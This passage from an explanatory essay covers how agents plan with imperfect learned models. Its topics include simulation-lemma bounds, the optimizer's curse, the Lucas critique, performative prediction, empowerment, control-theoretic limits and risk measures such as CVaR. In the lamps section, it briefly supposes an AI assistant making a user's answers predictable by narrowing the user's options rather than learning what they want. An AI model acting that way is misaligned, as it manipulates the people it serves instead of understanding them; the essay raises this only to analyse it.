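If γ is 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. An error of 0.01 in the rewards changes a policy's value by at most 1, but the standard bound for an equal error in the transition probabilities is 99. That bound is so high partly because its proof counts the same error more than once, so after enough steps the total misplaced probability exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr find the exact worst case by tracking the probability that the model still places correctly, which is at least (1 − e)^t after t steps if the transition error is e.

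| Share of probability misplaced at each step | Limit from the original lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

This worst case occurs, for example, when a delivery robot earns 1 per trip and its model leaves out a 1% chance per trip that the robot breaks down for good. The model's estimate of the value of the robot's work is then 100, but the true value is about 50.

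Misjudging a plan's value does no harm if the agent would have chosen that plan anyway. But the model may undervalue the best plan by B and overvalue a worse one by B, so an agent that picks the plan with the highest value in the model can lose up to 2B. The lemma also requires the model to be accurate for every state and action, including those the agent has little or no data on.

### When the loss is the square of the error

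The simulation lemma bounds the loss in the worst case. In many problems the loss is much smaller, because the payoff changes very little near the best action. The fishing company loses about 1% of its profit if its estimate is 10% too high and about 0.01% if it is 1% too high, so an error a tenth as large costs about a hundredth as much.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies an agent that controls a linear system with quadratic costs. The agent estimates how the system responds and uses the certainty-equivalent controller, which would be optimal if the estimate were exact. The paper proves that if the estimate is wrong by a small amount ε, the controller is wrong by an amount proportional to ε, and the extra cost is proportional to ε². This also holds when the agent has only partial, noisy measurements of the state. The proof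 assumes that the agent knows the costs, that its actions can keep the system stable, and that ε is below a threshold that depends on the system.

Since ε typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N observations, a hundred times as much data makes the agent's loss a hundred times smaller. The guarantee for an earlier controller, designed to withstand model errors, improves only tenfold with the same data. But that guarantee also covers larger errors, for which certainty-equivalent control might fail to keep the system stable. Mania and colleagues conclude that allowing for model error is important when uncertainty is moderate but hurts performance when uncertainty is very small.

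The threshold for ε can be extremely low. In 1978 the engineer John Doyle studied how much stronger or weaker an action's effect can be than in the model before an optimal controller makes the system unstable. If the agent sees the whole state, the standard optimal controller keeps the system stable as long as the effect is more than half as strong as in the model. Doyle showed that there is no such guarantee when the sensors are noisy. In his example, a system with two state variables, one sensor and one control, the optimal controller fails if the control is about 6% stronger than in the model. An excess of 0.01% is enough if the designer penalizes control effort only lightly and assumes strong disturbances, settings that engineers had often thought made a controller less sensitive to errors.

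An agent with noisy sensors is more fragile because it uses its model twice, first to estimate the hidden state, partly from the expected effects of its past actions, and then to choose its next action based on that estimate. If its actions have stronger effects than it expects, its estimate is off by an amount that depends on what it has just done, and that error affects its next action.

Doyle's result is compatible with that of Mania and colleagues. For any given system, the loss is proportional to the square of the model's error as long as the error is below some threshold, but no single threshold works for all systems. Doyle advised designers to test each controller's margin separately.

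### Why the best-looking option disappoints

These results don't depend on how the errors arose. But an agent that compares many options is more likely to choose one whose value it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average.

Suppose two options are both worth 0, and an agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so on average the chosen option looks 0.5 better than it is. This overestimate is called the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from the 2006 paper that introduced the name, in which three options are each worth 0 and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. With 100 such options, it averages about 2.5.

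If the options really are equally good, the agent is disappointed but loses nothing by its choice. The curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the agent can also take a familiar option that it knows is worth 1. At least one of the 100 others will almost certainly look better, so the agent will choose one of them and get 0. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) notes that the expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

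The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average value of similar options, and to shrink noisier estimates more. Suppose the true values of unfamiliar options have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1, and the estimates have an error variance of 1. An estimate of 2.5 should then shrink to 2.5 × 0.1/1.1, or about 0.23, and the agent will choose the familiar option. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options are otherwise alike, shrinking them lowers the forecast for the winner without changing which option wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to estimate the winner's value or avoid choosing a poor option.

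Checking a policy with a fitted model doesn't remove the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science*. All but two estimated a policy's benefits in a way that is prone to the curse. The papers gave several reasons to trust their estimates, such as accurate models, random assignment of treatments in the data, and splitting the sample. Bastani and colleagues show that large false benefits can appear even when all of these are in place.

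An agent that plans inside a learned simulator compares an enormous number of policies. If a simulated warehouse contains one shelf that a robot can drive through, a search for the fastest routes will send as many as possible through that shelf. The error might barely affect the simulator's average accuracy, yet the whole plan could depend on it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore propose choosing the simulator M̂ that has the smallest worst-case gap:

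min over M̂ of max over policies π of \|V(π in the real world) − V(π in M̂)\|,

where V is the value of a policy.

They treat this as a game in which one player looks for the policy for which the simulator's error is largest and the other corrects the simulator. They prove that finding this policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the simulator's one-step error. In their experiments, the method reduced prediction errors in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. A simulator built this way can leave out anything that doesn't affect rewards. If a television in the background shows static, a simulator without the static predicts the camera image badly but can still give every policy its correct value.

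### A model that works until the policy changes

A model can also fail because the agent uses it to choose a new policy. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that the models governments used to compare economic policies had this problem, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. Those models described how people had behaved under past policies, but people change their behaviour when they expect a different policy.

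Suppose unemployment in some country is 5% when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point by which inflation exceeds expectations:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For years a central bank has aimed for 2% inflation, and people have expected 2%. An economist who fits a line to the records finds that unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. This line predicts well as long as the bank keeps its target. The line also implies that 6% inflation would reduce unemployment to 3%. But if the bank adopts a 6% target, people come to expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 5%.

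Modeling the reaction itself would have avoided the error. The first equation holds under both policies because it includes expected inflation, which the second omits. The bank needs to know what will happen if it sets inflation at a given level, but the economist's line only describes what to expect after observing that level.

Even where nobody reacts to the agent, a model that fits past data well can be wrong about a new policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second simulation lemma for models fitted to data from one policy. Its limit on the error has two parts, one for the model's error on that policy's data and one for how much the new policy differs from the old. Improving the model on the existing data reduces only the first part. If the fishing company has always sold between 45 and 55 crates, a model may fit its records very well without accurately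 predicting what would happen at 100.

### When every hypothesis is false

Many theories of learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a condition called realizability or a "grain of truth". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* points out that this assumption is especially doubtful for an embedded agent, which is smaller than the world and so can't hold an exact model of all of it.

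A Bayesian agent's total loss can exceed that of its best hypothesis by only a limited amount, even if all its hypotheses are false. The agent predicts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses, so if it initially gives a hypothesis h weight w, it gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that h does. Its total loss on the logarithmic score is therefore at most log(1/w) more than that of h. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the agent's total loss is at most about 6.9 more than that of the best one, even over a million predictions.

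This guarantees only that the agent predicts about as well as its best hypothesis. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Both fit a fair coin equally badly, so the agent's beliefs depend on whether heads or tails happens to be ahead. When there have been ten more heads than tails, the agent is 98% sure of the first hypothesis. When there have been ten more tails than heads, it is 98% sure of the second, and it keeps switching between them forever as the tosses continue.

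Now suppose the agent can buy tickets that cost $0.55 and pay $1 if the coin lands on a side of its choice. It is nearly always confident enough in one of its hypotheses to think a ticket is worth almost $0.60. Each ticket is actually worth $0.50, so the agent loses 5 cents per ticket on average. An agent that never bought any would lose nothing. The guarantee about its predictions still holds, because its betting losses come from an error that both hypotheses share.

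MIRI notes that without realizability, an agent may also be badly calibrated, misjudge averages and hidden variables, or mistake what causes what. Causal mistakes are particularly serious for an agent that chooses actions by predicting their effects. MIRI considers AIXI, a theoretical agent whose hypotheses include every computer program that could generate its observations. Known proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, although the guarantee about its predictions does not.

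### Comparing an action with doing nothing

An agent can lose a lot by misjudging its own influence, so it helps to measure that influence separately. Biologists have studied how animals do this. Shaking a branch can feel much like touching one that is moving in the wind, but in the first case the person caused the sensation.

A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turns with the stripes to steady itself, but not when its own movement makes the stripes appear to move. If experimenters turn the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swaps its eyes, the fly begins to spin as soon as it moves by itself. Its movements now shift the image in the opposite direction from the one it expects, so its corrections make the error worse.

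Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, define an agent's own effect as the difference between what it would observe after acting and what it would observe after doing nothing. For an action a and a current observation x, this is

E[next observation \| x, do(a)] − E[next observation \| x, do(nothing)].

The agent trains one model to predict how its observations change after each action, including doing nothing. The prediction for doing nothing gives the outside influences. Subtracting it from the prediction for any other action gives the effect of that action. A robot that instead learns only from its own movements on flat ground may treat gravity as part of what its legs do, and then fall over on Mars.

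Suppose demand rises in the fishing company's market on a day when the company sells 50 crates. The profit per crate falls by only $25, so the company concludes that each crate it sells lowers the profit per crate by $0.50. With that estimate, it would lose all its profit on an ordinary day. If it sometimes stays away on similar days, it will see that the profit per crate would have risen by $25 without its sales. Its sales therefore lowered the profit per crate by $50, or $1 for each crate sold.

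The comparison assumes that outside influences are the same whether or not the agent acts, and that the effect of an action doesn't change over time. It also assumes that the agent's choice depends only on what it observes and includes in the comparison. If the company sells more when its staff have heard privately that prices are about to fall, the comparison will overstate the company's impact on prices. The agent also needs a suitable version of "doing nothing" to compare against, and doing nothing isn't always neutral. For example, the silence of Heitzig's oracle could itself cause a bank run.

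### Relearning from data the agent produced

Many agents refit their models as new data come in, but this can leave an error about their own influence in place. Suppose the fishing company is sure that its impact is $0.50 per crate, when it is really $1. It sells 100 crates, expecting $50 per crate, and makes nothing. It blames weak demand and lowers its estimate of p from $100 to $50, so the next day it sells 50 crates. The profit per crate is higher than it now expects, so it raises its estimate of p to $75 and sells 75 crates.

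After a few more rounds, the company settles at about 67 crates and a profit of $33 per crate, as its model predicts. The model is performatively stable, but the company earns $2,222 a day instead of the $2,500 it would earn by selling 50 crates. The model predicts a profit of about $42 per crate at 50 crates, while the actual profit would be $50. The company has no reason to try selling 50, because the model predicts that 67 is best.

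Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, discuss when refitting can reach the truth. They study active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act both to get the observations they prefer and to learn about the world. Their agent repeatedly collects data with its current policy, fits a model to them, and uses the model to find a better policy. They suggest three conditions:

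- The model has a separate entry for each state and action, and can represent the true environment.
- The agent infers the state from its observations as accurately as the model allows.
- Every policy it uses reaches all the states.

If these conditions hold, a change of policy affects how often the agent sees each transition, but not which transitions it sees or what it eventually learns about them. The fishing company fails the first condition because its fixed estimate of $0.50 rules out the truth. Even if it revised that estimate, it could not tell whether low profits came from weak demand or from its own sales if it always sold the same number of crates.

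Milosevic and colleagues hypothesize, but don't prove, that refitting converges under these conditions. They prove only that the cycle has at least one fixed point if the model's rewards and transition probabilities respond smoothly enough to the policy. The model at that point may still be wrong. They consider the third condition unlikely to hold in complex environments. An agent that seeks to learn will visit neglected states, but may not visit all of them often enough. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, their agent's model improved faster than the comparison agents' models, and an agent that sought only reward learned almost nothing.

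### What a capable agent must know

The simulation lemma shows that an accurate model makes good decisions possible. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a partial converse. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model, even if no one designed it to.

The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from each other, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. One can then work out each transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

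√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, one could ask a robot to make a stiff door open either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. The robot's choice shows which is easier for it to achieve. Repeating this with other numbers shows where its choice changes, and therefore roughly how likely the door is to open on each attempt.

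| True probability (P) | Steps in the longest goals (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 | 10% | 10.5 points |
| 50% | 5,001 | 10% | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 5,001 | 90% | 3.2 points |
| 0.1% | 51 | 10% | 0.7 points |

The third row shows that even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. In the last row, the error can be almost seven times the probability, so a capable agent may still model rare events poorly.

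Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The result doesn't apply to short-sighted agents. If an agent's goals concern only what happens immediately after its next action, its choices may carry no information about the transition probabilities, even if they are always optimal. Richens and colleagues show this by constructing a short-sighted agent that is optimal whatever the transition probability is. The result also requires the agent to be good at more than one task, because a fishing company that sells 50 crates out of habit earns the highest possible profit without knowing how it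 affects the price.

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't cover hidden states, or environments that change in response to the agent's policy. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than achieving many goals in one environment. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent may achieve every goal without knowing which causes the other, and then fail when someone changes one of them directly.

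## What can prediction not achieve when the agent's influence is limited?

An agent with an accurate model and a full view of the state may still be unable to bring about what it wants. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but can't change when they happen. More often an agent has some influence but too little, like a central bank that can set only one interest rate for several regions.

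### One interest rate for two regions

Suppose inflation is 5% in the north of a country and 1% in the south, and the central bank wants 2% in both. A rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by u points everywhere:

next north = north − u

next south = south − u

The bank's best choice is u = 1, which gives 4% in the north and 0% in the south and lowers the sum of the squared misses from 10 to 8. The bank cannot change the four-point gap between the regions, however well it forecasts.

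The reachable set contains all the states an agent can bring about from its starting point. Here it contains only pairs of rates four points apart. A system is controllable if the agent can get from any state to any other. Controllability is the counterpart of observability, which concerns what the agent can work out about the state.

One control can be enough for two variables if they respond differently over time. Suppose that half of any deviation from the target in the south disappears by itself each year. Measured from the target, the north starts at 3 and the south at −1, and the rule for the south becomes

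next south = 0.5 × south − u.

The bank can now bring both regions to the target in two years by choosing u = 6.5 and then u = −3.5. But after the first year, inflation would be −1.5% in the north and −5% in the south. Controllability guarantees only that some sequence of choices reaches the target, and the conditions along the way may be too harmful to accept.

For a linear system with n variables, engineers check whether the effects of the latest n actions point in n independent directions. In the first version of the example, last year's rate rise and this year's both lower the two regions equally, so their effects point in the same direction. In the second version, half of last year's effect on the south has faded, so the effects of the two rises point in independent directions.

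### Three lamps in a cellar

A cellar contains three lamps, and all eight on/off settings are equally likely. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits. Observing an event of probability p supplies −log₂ p bits, so one toss of a fair coin supplies one bit (Lozano-Durán and Arranz, 2022, *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*). Entropy is the average number of bits over all the possible events, which is 3 bits for the three lamps.

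One agent sees the lamps through a window but can't touch them. A second can't see them but has a button for each lamp that turns it off if it was on and on if it was off. A third can't see them either, but it has separate "on" and "off" buttons for each lamp, and it turns them all off.

| Agent | Information about the original setting | Settings within reach | Chance of predicting the final setting |
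|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the lamps, has no buttons | 3 bits | 1 | 100% |
| Has reversing buttons, sees nothing | 0 bits | 8 | 12.5% |
| Has on and off buttons, sees nothing | 0 bits | 8 | 100% |

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves that information, influence and accurate prediction can differ in these ways by any number of bits. The paper measures influence by empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry into a later state. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach from a given start. It is 0 bits for the first agent and 3 bits for each of the others.

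The second agent could reach any setting, but it doesn't know which buttons to press because that depends on the lamps' current setting, which the third agent doesn't need to know. Csaky calls the third agent's kind of control "strong overwrite authority", meaning that for any chosen final state, a single sequence of actions leads there from every possible start. An agent without it has to find out the parts of the state that determine the right action. An agent can also have influence over something irrelevant. For example, a robot can work a light switch but never learn whether a door is latched.

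The third agent predicts the lamps perfectly but has learned nothing about their original settings. Perfect prediction does imply that the agent is missing no more information about the original state than the final state has lost. Suppose an agent turns two lamps off, leaves the other alone, and predicts all three correctly. It must know how the untouched lamp was set, but it may not know how the other two were set, so it can be missing up to 2 bits.

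Prediction accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that learned the hidden state from one that erased it. In one of Csaky's test problems, an agent could make its final prediction perfect either by inspecting four hidden bits or by overwriting what it had to predict. An agent that overwrote it later succeeded only 6.2% of the time at a task that required the hidden bits, which is the rate for guessing among 16 possibilities. An AI assistant could similarly make a user's answers easy to predict by limiting the user to a few options, without learning what the user wanted.

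### Missing information and missing influence

Csaky measures missing information and missing influence separately. Missing information is the entropy that remains in the relevant part of the hidden state after all the agent's observations, which is also the smallest number of further bits that could determine that part. Missing influence is log₂ of the number of final states that matter, minus the agent's empowerment over them.

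Suppose a caretaker can see the first two of three lamps but can switch only the third. The caretaker is missing 1 bit of information and 3 − 1 = 2 bits of influence. The caretaker also can't switch either of the lamps they can see, a problem that these two shortfalls don't measure.

Sometimes an agent needs influence to get information. If the cellar door is locked, the caretaker has to unlock it before looking inside. Unlocking the door reveals nothing about the lamps, so an agent that values only what its next action will reveal has no reason to do it. In another of Csaky's test problems, such an agent could fail to take the only first step that made a later observation possible.

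Information and influence can also share a channel's limited capacity. The caretaker might work from another city, with actions and observations connected only by a link that carries at most b bits in total. Csaky proves that in this case, the information flowing from actions to later observations, plus the information flowing from observations to later actions, can't exceed b. If b is 3 and the caretaker's actions determine 2 bits of later observations, the caretaker's observations can determine at most 1 bit of later actions. A link with more capacity, or separate links for seeing and acting, would relax the limit.

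### What a bit of observation is worth

Observation helps an agent to control a system, but only up to a limit. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure control by how far it reduces the entropy of the system. They prove that

reduction with observation ≤ largest reduction without observation + I,

where I is the information about the initial state that the agent's choice of action carries. Each bit the agent observes can therefore remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed blind.

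If an agent doesn't look at a lamp, a button that switches it from on to off or off to on can't reduce the uncertainty about its state. A lamp that was equally likely to be on or off remains so whether or not the agent presses the button. If the agent sees the lamp and presses the button only when it is on, the lamp is certain to end up off, so one bit of observation has removed one bit of uncertainty. An "off" button removes the same bit without any observation, because the lamp ends up off whichever state it started in.

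Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, work out what happens with a noisy sensor. Suppose the sensor is wrong 10% of the time and the agent reverses the lamp whenever the sensor shows it as on. The lamp then ends up on with probability 10%, and its remaining entropy is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits.

The agent has removed 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The sensor supplied the same amount, so the agent could not have removed more by using it differently. With a sensor like this for each of the three lamps, the agent would get all three off about 73% of the time.

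Agents often remove less uncertainty with their observations than the bound allows. If the lamp is initially on only 20% of the time, the same sensor supplies about 0.36 bits of information, but the same rule removes only 0.25 bits of uncertainty. The agent at the window gets 3 bits of information but removes no uncertainty, because everyone who hasn't looked is as uncertain about the lamps as before.

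The limit is strictest where every available action increases uncertainty, as in some chaotic systems. Suppose each action at least doubles any small error in a machine's position. The agent needs at least one new bit of observation per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. To keep the machine within an 8-centimetre interval, the agent has to measure its position to within a 4-centimetre interval at every step.

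Precise control requires low entropy, but low entropy doesn't guarantee the outcome the agent wants. An agent that wants the lamps off but is certain to leave them on has failed completely, even though it has removed all the uncertainty.

### Weak connections are hard to learn

The bound says nothing about how the agent learned what its actions do, and this is especially hard to learn where its influence is weak. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, begin with a system of two variables:

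next x = x + αy + noise

next y = u + noise

For example, x could be the error in a tank's temperature and y the position of an unmarked tap. The error accumulates unless the agent corrects it, which it can do only through y. If α is 0, the tap does nothing and the system isn't controllable. If α is tiny but not 0, the system is controllable, but the agent has to find out whether α is positive or negative, because turning the tap the wrong way makes the error grow. The number of observations this takes grows without limit as α approaches 0.

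Requiring every connection to have some minimum strength μ removes this extreme case, but a long chain of connections can still be very hard to learn. If the agent acts on one end of a chain to control the other, and each connection passes on only a share μ = 0.5 of the effect, less than a thousandth of the effect remains after ten connections. Tsiamis and colleagues construct two such chains that differ only in the sign of the last connection, and show that a controller that works for one fails for the other.

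The difficulty depends on the controllability index κ, the number of steps an action needs before its effects can cover every direction. For a chain with a single control, κ is the number of variables. If the agent's average squared action is at most 1, and it may fail with probability at most δ, then in the worst case it needs at least

½ × (1/μ)^(2κ − 2) × ((1 − μ)/μ)² × ln(1/(3δ))

observations. With μ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, this gives:

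| Variables in the chain (κ) | Observations needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 243 |
| 10 | 249,000 |
| 20 | 261 billion |

A chain can also be hard to learn because it is too sensitive. If each variable adds up all the past values of the one before it, a small change at one end can become a very large one at the other. The agent then learns easily that its actions matter, but every experiment incurs a large loss. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the extra loss from learning to control such systems over T rounds can grow as √T multiplied by a factor exponential in κ.

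Both structures have few controls and many variables that the agent can reach only through other variables. If κ is small compared with the number of variables and every connection is strong enough, learning is much easier, because the amount of data needed grows only as a power of the number of variables.

In the weak chain, random disturbances affect only the far end, so the agent can learn about the connections only from its own faint signals. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether disturbances throughout the chain would make learning easy. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* that learning can still be hard with such disturbances. They construct pairs of unstable systems so similar that their data look almost the same, yet no single controller of the standard linear kind stabilises both.

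In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, an agent had limited influence over a system and knew everything about it except one number, which was easy to estimate. Even so, with certainty-equivalent control, the amount of data it needed to stabilise the system in 90% of 200 runs grew exponentially with the number of variables. Mania and colleagues showed that model errors below a certain threshold do little harm to control, but in these systems the threshold shrinks exponentially as the number of variables grows. An agent could therefore predict each next state almost perfectly and still build a controller that fails.

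### Measuring influence over people

Nobody has a full model of how a population reacts to a search engine or a navigation app, but it is possible to measure a firm's influence without one. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data:

P = max over actions f of the average over people of E[distance between z and z_f].

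Here z is a person's data now, and z_f is what the data would be if the firm took action f. Suppose a navigation app has 1,000 users, and the distance between z and z_f is 1 if a driver changes roads and 0 otherwise. If the most disruptive change to the app's recommendations would make 200 drivers change roads, its performative power is 0.2.

A firm's performative power, P, limits how much it can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to current data has an expected loss at most 4LP above that of the performatively optimal model, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. A firm with no performative power therefore can't do better than fitting its current data. Such a firm, unlike the fishing company, resembles a seller too small to affect the market price.

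Hardt and colleagues use a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam to show how one might measure P. The study compared advertisements whose ranking scores were close to the cut-off between the first and second positions. Being first instead of second added 0.0048 clicks per showing to a base of about 0.0233, an increase of 21%.

The search engine's performative power over clicks is then at least 0.0048, since swapping two advertisements is one of the actions it can take. Extending this result from single searches to the whole population assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what others click. The true figure could be much higher, because the study covers only this one kind of change.

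Competition usually reduces performative power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that Morgenstern already distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones. Suppose firms with the same loss share a population equally, and each accounts for its own small influence. Hardt and colleagues show that as the number of firms grows, an equilibrium in which they all use the same model approaches a performatively stable one. If the firms colluded, they would have a monopoly's influence and choose a performatively optimal model.

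### Better predictions and worse loans

The performatively optimal model has a lower loss for the firm, but the people it predicts may be worse off. Hardt and colleagues show this with applicants who can change their features to get accepted. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose credit score reaches a threshold. Applicants whose unaltered score is above 600 are more likely than not to repay. Everyone values a loan at 50 units and can raise their score at a cost of 1 unit per point, but raising it doesn't make them more likely to repay.

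If the lender fits its model to honest scores, it sets the cutoff at 600. Applicants with honest scores between 550 and 600 then raise their scores to 600 and get loans, although most will default. A lender that anticipates this sets the cutoff at 650. Only applicants with honest scores of at least 600 find it worthwhile to reach 650, so the lender's predictions are as accurate as if nobody had changed their score.

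| Honest score | Applicant's net gain with the bar at 600 | Applicant's net gain with the bar at 650 |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 10 | 0 (no loan) |
| 600 | 50 | 0 |
| 620 | 50 | 20 |
| 640 | 50 | 40 |
| 660 | 50 | 50 |

No applicant gains from the better predictions, and many lose. An applicant with an honest score of 600 repays as reliably as before but now spends the loan's whole value on qualifying for it. Avoiding bad loans may benefit the lender's other customers, but the table doesn't include those customers.

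The lender can raise the bar this far only because applicants have no other option. If each could get something worth 30 units elsewhere, they would spend at most 20 on qualifying, and the lender's best bar would be 620. If two lenders offer identical loans, applicants choose the one with the lower bar. Hardt and colleagues prove that neither lender then has any performative power in a symmetric equilibrium, provided that both choose only among bars at which they don't lose money. For high-stakes uses such as credit scoring, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) recommends redesigning models to avoid social harm instead of relying on automatic retraining.

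Hardt and colleagues stress that showing a firm has power is not enough to show that it does harm. A firm could use the same influence to help people, but its objective may give it no reason to. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) studies a platform that influences users' behaviour by deciding how many people see each post. In one example, three designs serve the platform's goal equally well but lead to different levels of user welfare and polarisation.

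## Why can good average accuracy still lead to bad decisions about risk?

An agent with plenty of influence and a model that is accurate on average can still choose a ruinous action. Averaging over the possible outcomes of one action can hide a small chance of disaster, and averaging over many situations can hide that some actions make disaster more likely than others.

### Two losses with the same average

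Suppose a warehouse owner can pay $1,000 a year for a night guard who prevents fires. Without a guard, there is a 1% chance each year of a fire that costs $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 either way, so a model that predicts only expected losses gives the owner no reason to prefer either choice.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) shows the difference. It is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, such as the worst 1%. For a share q,

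CVaR = (1/q) × ∫₀^q L(u) du,

where L(u) is the loss that the owner exceeds with probability u. The worst 1% of years without a guard all have a fire, so the CVaR at 1% is $100,000. With a guard it is $1,000. Banks have long used a simpler measure, value at risk (VaR), which is L(q) itself, the loss they expect to exceed in no more than a share q of cases.

| Choice | Expected loss | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 1% |
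|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a guard | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risk a fire | $1,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

Going without a guard looks better by VaR at 5%, because fires are too rare to affect this measure. CVaR has a different weakness, which is that a 1% chance of losing $100,000 has the same CVaR at 1% as a certain loss of $100,000. An agent that minimised only CVaR at 1% would therefore be indifferent between them. This makes CVaR more useful as a limit alongside the expected loss than as a replacement for it.

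### One forecast for every action

Suppose an investment fund has a 1% chance of a disastrous loss in an ordinary month and a 2% chance in a month when it takes a large position. It takes a large position in 10% of months. A forecaster who ignores the fund's position announces the average every month:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 1.1%.

This forecast is perfectly calibrated, since disasters follow it 1.1% of the time, but it is 45% too low in months with a large position. Suppose a disaster costs $100 million and a large position earns an extra $0.5 million. The position adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, which costs $1 million on average, so the fund loses an average of $0.5 million by taking it. A fund that relies on the forecast will still think the position is worth taking.

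The problem barely shows up in ordinary measures of accuracy. The expected squared error is 0.010879 for the average forecast and 0.010870 for a forecaster who announces 1% or 2% as appropriate, an improvement of less than a tenth of a percent. Checking the months with a large position separately doesn't help much. There would be about 100 such months in 1,000, with two expected disasters rather than the 1.1 implied by the forecast, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

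The average also depends on what the fund does. If the fund takes a large position every month because of the forecast, the chance of disaster is 2% every month, and the forecast is no longer right even on average.

The fund needs a conditional forecast, with a separate probability for each position. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a controller that makes this kind of forecast, using recent history to predict the probability that each action it considers will soon cause a safety violation. It then uses that probability to weight two estimates of the action's value, and falls back on preset rules when the risk is too high.

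### Equal risks, unequal benefits

Even a correct probability of disaster doesn't show whether acting would help. Suppose a hospital has one course of a drug and three patients who might receive it:

| Patient | Risk of death without the drug | Risk of death with the drug | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| B | 20% | 20% | None |
| C | 10% | 2% | 8 points |

Patients A and B are at equal risk, but only A can benefit from treatment. If the hospital had two courses of treatment and gave them to the patients at highest risk, it would waste one on B and leave C untreated. The radiotherapy model likewise ranked patients by prognosis instead of by how much they would benefit.

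*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) describes the distinction using loss and regret. The regret of an action in a given state is its expected loss minus the loss of the best action available there. Leaving either patient untreated has the same high loss, but the regret is 15 points for A and zero for B, because B had no better option. An alarm based only on loss would therefore not distinguish between the two patients.

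### Does expected utility already cover this?

One can answer all these examples with expected utility theory. If a model gives the full distribution of outcomes for each action, and the agent's utility reflects how much each outcome matters, the agent can choose the action with the highest expected utility, because concern about disasters is already part of the utility.

Suppose the warehouse owner has $200,000 in total and values wealth by its logarithm, so that losing half of it is equally bad at any level of wealth. Paying for the guard lowers the owner's utility by 0.0050, while risking the fire lowers it by 0.01 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0069 on average. The owner should therefore hire the guard, and this would hold at any price up to about $1,380.

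A company with 10,000 such warehouses, by contrast, can expect about 100 fires a year and will hardly ever have more than 130, if the fires are independent. It can treat $1,000 per warehouse as an ordinary cost. If it planned for the worst 1% of outcomes for each building, it would buy protection it doesn't need. But if one drought could set off fires everywhere, the company should worry about the worst years for all its warehouses together.

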